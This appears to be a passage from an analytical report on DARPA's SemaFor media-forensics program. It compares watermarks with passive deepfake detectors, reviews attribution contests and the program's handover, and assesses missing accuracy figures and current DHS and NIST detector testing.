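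The gain on viral images is useful but modest, and the method works best once many copies are available, when much of the audience has already seen the image. Guillaro and colleagues left deliberate manipulation for future work. A forger could perhaps make the method give wrong results by posting misleading copies.

### Passive detectors against watermarks

Passive detectors look for accidental traces, whereas a watermark is a trace that the maker of a generator deliberately adds to every image. A common design hides a string of bits in the image, and the detector flags an image if enough of the bits it reads match that string. With 32 bits, a random string matches 27 or more about once in 18,000 tries, so false alarms can be very rare.

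Guo and colleagues compared five passive detectors, two of them commercial, with four watermarking methods. The study appeared in June 2026 at *Synthetic & Adversarial ForEnsics*, a workshop at the computer vision conference CVPR, but the generators it tested date from 2024 or earlier. On unaltered images, the watermark detectors were 99 to 100 percent accurate. The best of the three passive detectors that the researchers trained averaged 96.5 percent, even though its training images came from the same generators as the test images. On images with alterations not included in training, the watermark detectors were about 95 percent accurate, ten points higher than the passive ones.

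Hive, the better of the two commercial detectors, correctly classified all 200 untouched images, but its accuracy fell to 88 percent after the researchers added noise. Two watermarking methods stayed at 100 percent in the same test.

Watermarks also did better against attackers who could only submit images to a detector and see its answers. Attempts to make a real photograph appear watermarked either failed or visibly damaged it. But no detector the researchers attacked withstood someone with full knowledge of how it worked. Small changes could make each one miss every fake or flag every real photograph, though the watermark detectors required somewhat larger changes. Anyone who downloads one of SemaFor's openly released detectors has full knowledge of how it works.

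The comparison also assumes that every fake has a watermark. If generators that add watermarks made 60 percent of the fakes on a platform, even a perfect watermark detector would miss the other 40 percent, and forgers would have reason to use generators that don't add them. Guo and colleagues recommend watermarks where they are available, but accept that older images and those from modified public models still require passive detectors.

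### Naming the generator

If a company watermarks the images its generator makes, the watermark can identify the generator. For other images, analysts have to infer the generator from traces it leaves in the image. Closed-set attribution software chooses from a fixed list of generators, while open-set software can also label the generator as unknown.

A closed-set system typically converts its scores into percentages that add up to 100 across a fixed list of known generators. If an image comes from a generator too new to be on the list, the system still divides the full 100 percent among the listed ones and may give an older product a high percentage. Retraining a listed generator can cause the same error because it changes the network's filter weights, and Corvi and colleagues found that a generator's fingerprint depends partly on those weights.

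Open-set attribution doesn't force the system to choose a known generator, but it needs a cutoff for "unknown". A strict cutoff rejects compressed images from known generators, while a loose one attributes images from new generators to known ones. In *Team NYCU at Defactify4*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested an existing method that uses a separate classifier for each of five generators. If none of them finds a match, the method labels the image real, so it mislabels any image from a sixth generator, either as real or as the work of one of the five.

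Yang and colleagues competed in Defactify 4.0, a 2025 workshop contest on detecting synthetic images and naming their generator. *Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (Roy, Imanpour and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for ten teams. The contest scored systems by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if a system finds most items of a class and is usually right when it names that class. The best F1 was 0.83 for detection but 0.50 for choosing among five generators. The organizers' simple baselines scored 0.80 and 0.45.

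Roy and colleagues call detection "a tractable problem" based on this evidence, which seems optimistic. The training set had five synthetic images for every real one. If the test set had the same mix, labeling every image synthetic would have scored 0.76.

The low score for naming generators is probably due mainly to the organizers' alteration of images in the final test. On the validation images, Yang and colleagues' two methods named the generator with F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.995. The team scored 0.49 in the final test, although it had trained on compressed, blurred, noisy and darkened images. Roy and colleagues suggest that generators increasingly share the artifacts that reveal an image as synthetic, while the differences between generators are subtle and easily lost in processing. The near-perfect validation score suggests that the five generators left distinct traces and that processing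 destroyed them.

Text attribution was more accurate in a companion contest. Roy, Singh and colleagues (2026), in a paper also titled *Findings of the Counter Turing Test*, report a best F1 of 1.00 for detecting AI-written text and 0.95 for identifying which of six language models wrote it. The test texts came from the same collection as the training texts, which paired New York Times articles with synthetic counterparts. Even so, the fifth-best team scored only 0.63 on attribution. Both contests were closed-set, so the results do not show how the systems would handle an unknown generator.

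### From tools to people and organizations

SemaFor also funded a public challenge, DARPA's *AI Forensics Open Research Challenge Evaluations*, which included a task on talking-head avatars scheduled to start in July 2024. These avatars are synthetic videos of a person speaking, in which a real performer supplies the movements. Entrants had to decide whether the performer was the person shown or someone else, whom DARPA called the puppeteer.

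The question matters because people also use avatars for honest purposes, such as video meetings or training courses. SemaFor's person-of-interest models may offer one approach, since a puppeteer's habits of movement may carry over to the avatar. But the challenge announcement gives no results.

DARPA also wanted to know whether software could determine if a person had authorized such a video. Identifying the performer would not be enough, because an actor might license her face to a company that has someone else supply the movements, or perform for a video herself without agreeing to its release.

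Identifying the organization behind a piece of media is harder than identifying the tool that made it, because thousands of unrelated people may use the same generator. The Next Wave states that SemaFor's attribution analytics, which the program evaluated in 29 tasks, covered media from "human organizations" as well as automated techniques. It gives no accuracy figures for either. Turek's NewsWire example was an easier problem than attributing an anonymous propaganda post, because the story included the name of its supposed source.

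The writing-style research by Andrews and colleagues is closer to what an analyst would need for such a post, but it was not part of SemaFor. Their article credits Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Johns Hopkins University and the Defense Department, with some of the funding from HIATUS, a program on authorship run by IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm. The researchers say their method can help link anonymous accounts run by the same person.

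Linking two accounts by writing style does not reveal who employs their author. To connect the author to an organization, an analyst would need text already known to come from that organization. The method also responds partly to subject matter, so it could overstate the similarity between two strangers writing about the same war. A language model can also imitate a particular author's style on request.

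In their article on SemaFor in the same issue, Wil Corvey and his co-authors suggest that future research could reconstruct all the steps someone took to make a piece of media, including manual edits. A group's working habits might then connect its media to other evidence from cybersecurity investigations. This would depend on traces of each step surviving later compression and reposting.

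## What the program left behind, and how it was judged

Wil Corvey, who took over SemaFor in 2022, and four co-authors wrote the most detailed official account of its results, a 2025 article in The Next Wave, the National Security Agency's journal. According to the article, the program tested its analytics in 34 detection, 29 attribution and 13 characterization tasks, designed with advice from the organizations expected to use the software. Almost 200 analytics became available for the program's shared interface, and the researchers tested many hundreds more. The article doesn't state what an analytic had to achieve to be included in the interface, or how accurate any of them were.

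DARPA's *Deepfake Defense Tech Ready for Commercialization, Transition* (2024) attributes "hundreds of analytics and methods" to SemaFor and MediFor combined. MediFor alone had produced more than a hundred techniques.

The interface could run on anything from a distributed cloud to a single laptop. Halfway through the program, DARPA formed "start-up teams", each adapting analytics, tests and screen designs to one group of prospective users. It also held quarterly workshops where users tried the system and got help with technical problems. SemaFor contributed modules to an intelligence-community course on recognizing manipulated media, which ran for the 13th time in 2024. Government analysts therefore had access to the software and to the people who wrote it, but the article has no figures on how many kept using the software.

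### What "risk reduction" means

Corvey and his co-authors conclude that the two programs provided "foundational risk reduction" for media forensics, which they describe as a rapidly expanding commercial field. Risk here means the chance that a project will fail technically. Suppose a company could spend $10 million on a detector that would earn $30 million if it worked. With a 25 percent chance of success, the expected return is $7.5 million, so the company should not build it. If public research identifies the promising methods and raises the chance to 50 percent, the expected return is $15 million and the company should go ahead. The agency's research has then been useful even if the agency never sells or deploys a product itself.

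Reducing risk is a reasonable goal for an agency that funds speculative work, but almost any competent program would meet it, because even research that rules out a method reduces risk by showing companies what to avoid. The benefit also fades quickly in this field. Knowing that a method worked on the generators of 2022 only slightly reduces the risk of a product planned for 2026. The NSA was also a partner in both programs, so the verdict comes from people who helped shape the work they were judging.

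### The handover

DARPA began passing the work to others in March 2024, six months before SemaFor ended. It opened a catalog of the program's open-source software and planned to add analytics as they matured. Turek told CSIS that these were reference implementations, working examples that companies could develop into products. He argued that the government could not be the only funder of such defenses. He also said that commercial products are sometimes the most efficient way to spread a technology through the Defense Department, because the supplier has other customers and the department avoids some of the usual problems of paying for upkeep.

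At the same time, DARPA announced AI FORCE, a series of challenges open to researchers outside the program. The schedule in DARPA's *Avatar Attribution Synthetic Talking-Head Videos* lists four. In the first, from May 6 to June 30, 2024, entrants had to separate fully synthetic images from real ones, including real ones edited without AI. In the second, in June, they had to identify which model had made an image. The avatar challenge was due in July and one on synthetic audio in August. The schedule doesn't include scores or winners.

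In March 2025 DARPA signed a cooperative research agreement with the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the nonprofit UL Research Institutes. According to DARPA's *Furthering deepfake defenses* (2025), the institute would manage AI FORCE, announce its results and award research grants at academic conferences. The clearest product of the institute's work since then is the SAFE challenges, which are open tests run partly by people who had run SemaFor's closed ones. The paper on the audio challenge, by Trapeznikov and colleagues, has three authors from Aptima, a company that helped test SemaFor's analytics, and one from the institute, its executive director Jill Crisman.

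In May 2025, DARPA's Commercial Strategy Office gave Aptima a contract to "explore commercial pathways" for turning SemaFor's analytics into products. Aptima (2025) describes itself as the program's test and evaluation lead, although DARPA had originally assigned SemaFor's testing to PAR Government Systems. Biometric Update's *DARPA taps Aptima to bring media forensics to market amid deepfake surge* adds that the new work meant finding markets and developing prototypes for use outside the military. The article mentions newsroom tools, browser extensions and connections to platforms such as YouTube only as possibilities. By late 2026, neither DARPA nor Aptima appears to have announced a product.

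The same article quotes DARPA's budget request for fiscal year 2025, which began just after SemaFor ended. In the request, DARPA repeated the program's founding argument to Congress almost unchanged. By then, some of the researchers it had funded already expected visible errors to disappear. No later budget document appears to report what the program achieved.

### Evidence of use

In the best-documented transfer to a government office, DARPA gave some of MediFor's algorithms to the Joint AI Center, then the Pentagon's office for adopting AI. The center assessed the algorithms and demonstrated them to the military. Gregory Allen, a former employee of the center who interviewed Turek at CSIS, called it a customer. DARPA said in March 2025 that it was "actively transitioning" SemaFor technologies to the US government, but it did not name the agencies receiving them.

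Kitware, which led one of the four analytics teams, states in *DARPA SemaFor* that its image algorithms were "instrumental in uncovering" manipulation campaigns such as Doppelganger, a Russian operation that imitated the websites of Western news organizations. If true, this would be the best evidence that the program worked in practice, because Doppelganger closely resembles the NewsWire story in Turek's 2019 slides.

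Kitware, a contractor, calls its own algorithms "instrumental", but it does not identify an image, a date or an investigator who used its software, and there appears to be no independent confirmation. The algorithms may have helped, though investigators can also expose cloned websites without media forensics, for example by checking who registered the web addresses.

### Problems the program left open

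Characterization accounted for only 13 of the program's 76 tasks, and Turek called it probably the hardest problem. In 2024 he reported some progress toward a taxonomy of malicious uses. The program made the problem more manageable by concentrating on a core set of propaganda techniques, which are easier to test for because labelers can often agree on whether a text uses loaded language or appeals to fear. But a charity raising money for famine relief may do both, so an analytic could identify the techniques correctly without showing whether the writer meant harm.

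Kitware says it is still developing "open-set" characterization, meaning software that can handle intentions outside a list fixed in advance. Its earlier software therefore seems to have been limited to a fixed list, as closed-set attribution is.

Corvey and his co-authors name another gap, combinations of manual edits and processing by platforms. These combinations can affect all three kinds of analytic, and the article concludes that they "deserve evaluation". Ten kinds of edit alone allow 820 sequences of one, two or three different edits, before varying the strength of each.

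The order of edits also matters. JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of eight by eight pixels. If someone compresses a picture and then halves its width and height, the old blocks shrink to four by four pixels, but if they halve it first, the blocks keep their normal size. An analytic trained on one order may do badly on the other.

The article proposes "process recovery", or reconstructing all the steps that produced a file. An analyst could then see when to distrust a detector, for example because the file had undergone an edit that usually makes that detector fail. But process recovery is harder than detection, since the software has to recognize every step and put them in order. The proposal, made after the program had ended, was a fairly frank admission that good scores on separate tasks don't guarantee good performance on files with a complicated history.

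### The missing accuracy figures

DARPA did not say in its March 2024 or March 2025 announcements whether the analytics met Turek's numerical targets, and no accuracy figure for the program as a whole appears to be public. Trapeznikov and colleagues note that SemaFor's evaluations were closed to researchers outside the program.

DARPA could have published a table of error rates for its 76 tasks without revealing any test files. The SAFE organizers published the scores but kept their test data secret, with good reason, since anyone who has the data can tune a detector, or a fake, to it. DARPA might have withheld a few results that would have shown forgers which kinds of fake to make.

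SemaFor's researchers published extensively on individual methods. Kitware alone reports nearly 50 peer-reviewed papers, and it has released benchmark datasets. Other researchers can examine the methods through these papers, but the papers don't replace a common test of the whole system. They also often rely on academic datasets, which Chandra and colleagues found to be out of date and unrepresentative of the deepfakes in circulation.

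Outside assessments from the program's last year dealt mostly with detection in general. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, concluded in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2024) that current detectors had "limited effectiveness in real-world scenarios", citing problems such as poor recordings and generators missing from the training data. It added that disinformation can keep spreading after someone has identified it as fake. Even perfect analytics would not solve that problem. GAO did not evaluate SemaFor itself.

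GAO also expected better generators to eliminate telltale signs such as abnormal blinking. Kitware lists blinking patterns among the cues its video detectors use. Blinking may stay useful for longer in the person-of-interest models, which look for one person's habits.

The Nextgov/FCW article *The imitation game* (2024) puts DARPA's spending on SemaFor and a related project, RED, at more than $100 million. RED tries to identify the algorithms and training data behind deceptive media. The article credits SemaFor with higher detection rates than commercial products but gives no figures. Its only accuracy figures come from a 2019 Facebook contest, in which the best detectors were right 82 percent of the time on Facebook's training data and 65 percent of the time on new deepfakes.

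Nextgov/FCW objected that none of these tools could determine with certainty whether media was manipulated and that they could at best give a probability. This criticism is weaker than it sounds, because doctors and courts often act on probabilities. But the probabilities need to be accurate, so that about nine in ten of the files a system rates 90 percent likely to be fake are fake. Users can check this only with results from files like their own, and those results are missing for SemaFor.

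### Was seeding the field enough?

Corvey said in March 2024 that DARPA's investments had "seeded an opportunity space". That is a reasonable goal to judge the program by, because trained researchers and well-run tests last longer than detectors. An analytic finished in 2021 would probably need retraining or replacement by 2026. Turek told CSIS that DARPA sometimes funds a program mainly to create a research community that the Defense Department needs, and sometimes to get a tool to soldiers quickly. SemaFor did some of both, but its lasting results are mostly in building a research community.

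The later contests support this view. The Naples group, which won the SAFE video challenge, had done research for SemaFor. The Milan group, which won the audio challenge, was also connected to the program, since The Next Wave cites a paper on video metadata by researchers from Purdue and Milan as an example of SemaFor's work. Former SemaFor testers helped create the new contests. It is hard to say how much of this DARPA caused, because some of these groups were already prominent in media forensics and might have done similar work with other funding. Still, several years of funding and work on shared problems very likely helped.

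The number of analytics is much weaker evidence. Two hundred analytics might cover 200 different weaknesses in fakes, or they might include dozens of similar detectors that all fail on the same new generator. Workshop attendance and catalog downloads are also weak evidence, because people try many tools that they don't keep.

Seeding the field was a proper goal, but DARPA could have published its evaluation results as well. That goal makes their absence a greater loss, because a company deciding whether to build on an analytic from the catalog needs to know how often it fails, and on what. Without those figures, the company has to repeat much of the testing that the government already paid for, so the program reduced the company's risk by less than it could have.

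### Who tests detectors for the government now

The Department of Homeland Security runs the largest recent trials at its Maryland Test Facility, but they cover a narrower problem than SemaFor did. When someone opens an account on a phone, software may compare a selfie with the photograph on an identity document, check that the document is genuine, and check that a live person is in front of the camera. The first round of the department's Remote Identity Validation Rally, in 2025, tested commercial products for all three tasks.

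In the DHS RIVR tests, systems did best at matching faces. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that 16 vendors and 1,632 volunteers took part. Ten of the 16 systems met all the minimum thresholds and five met the stricter goals, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*.

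Of seven document-checking systems, one met the target for rejecting fraudulent documents and another met the target for accepting genuine ones, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. None met both, so a buyer would have had to choose between accepting too many fraudulent documents and turning away too many honest customers.

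Results varied widely among the 18 systems that check for a live person. The best, from Identy.io, missed none of the attacks in the test, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. Its true error rate could still be above zero. If testers made 300 independent attempts and the system caught every one, for instance, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1 percent.

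These tests used attacks presented to a camera, such as a photograph or a mask. A forger can bypass the camera by feeding synthetic video directly into the app, so success against masks is little evidence of success against deepfakes. The department has since added deepfake detection to its benchmarks. *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* (Singal, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the department had set benchmarks for the second rally and planned tougher datasets, recurring tests and named results for a third. Naming vendors would help buyers, because the first round's document results were anonymous. In September, the department had also invited applications to share deepfake data, according to a notice listed by Newsroom America.

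The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests detectors of more general fakes. Its tests start with synthetic faces that belong to no real person, then move to swapped faces and bodies, changed settings, and adversarial changes that still look realistic to people. Its Open Media Forensics Challenge is meant to provide year-over-year comparisons and help move research from the laboratory to field tests. The plan for that challenge (NIST, 2025) includes "event verification", in which a system must decide whether the available evidence supports a claim. Of the current government tests, this is the closest to SemaFor's original problem of a news story whose words, pictures and sound do not agree.
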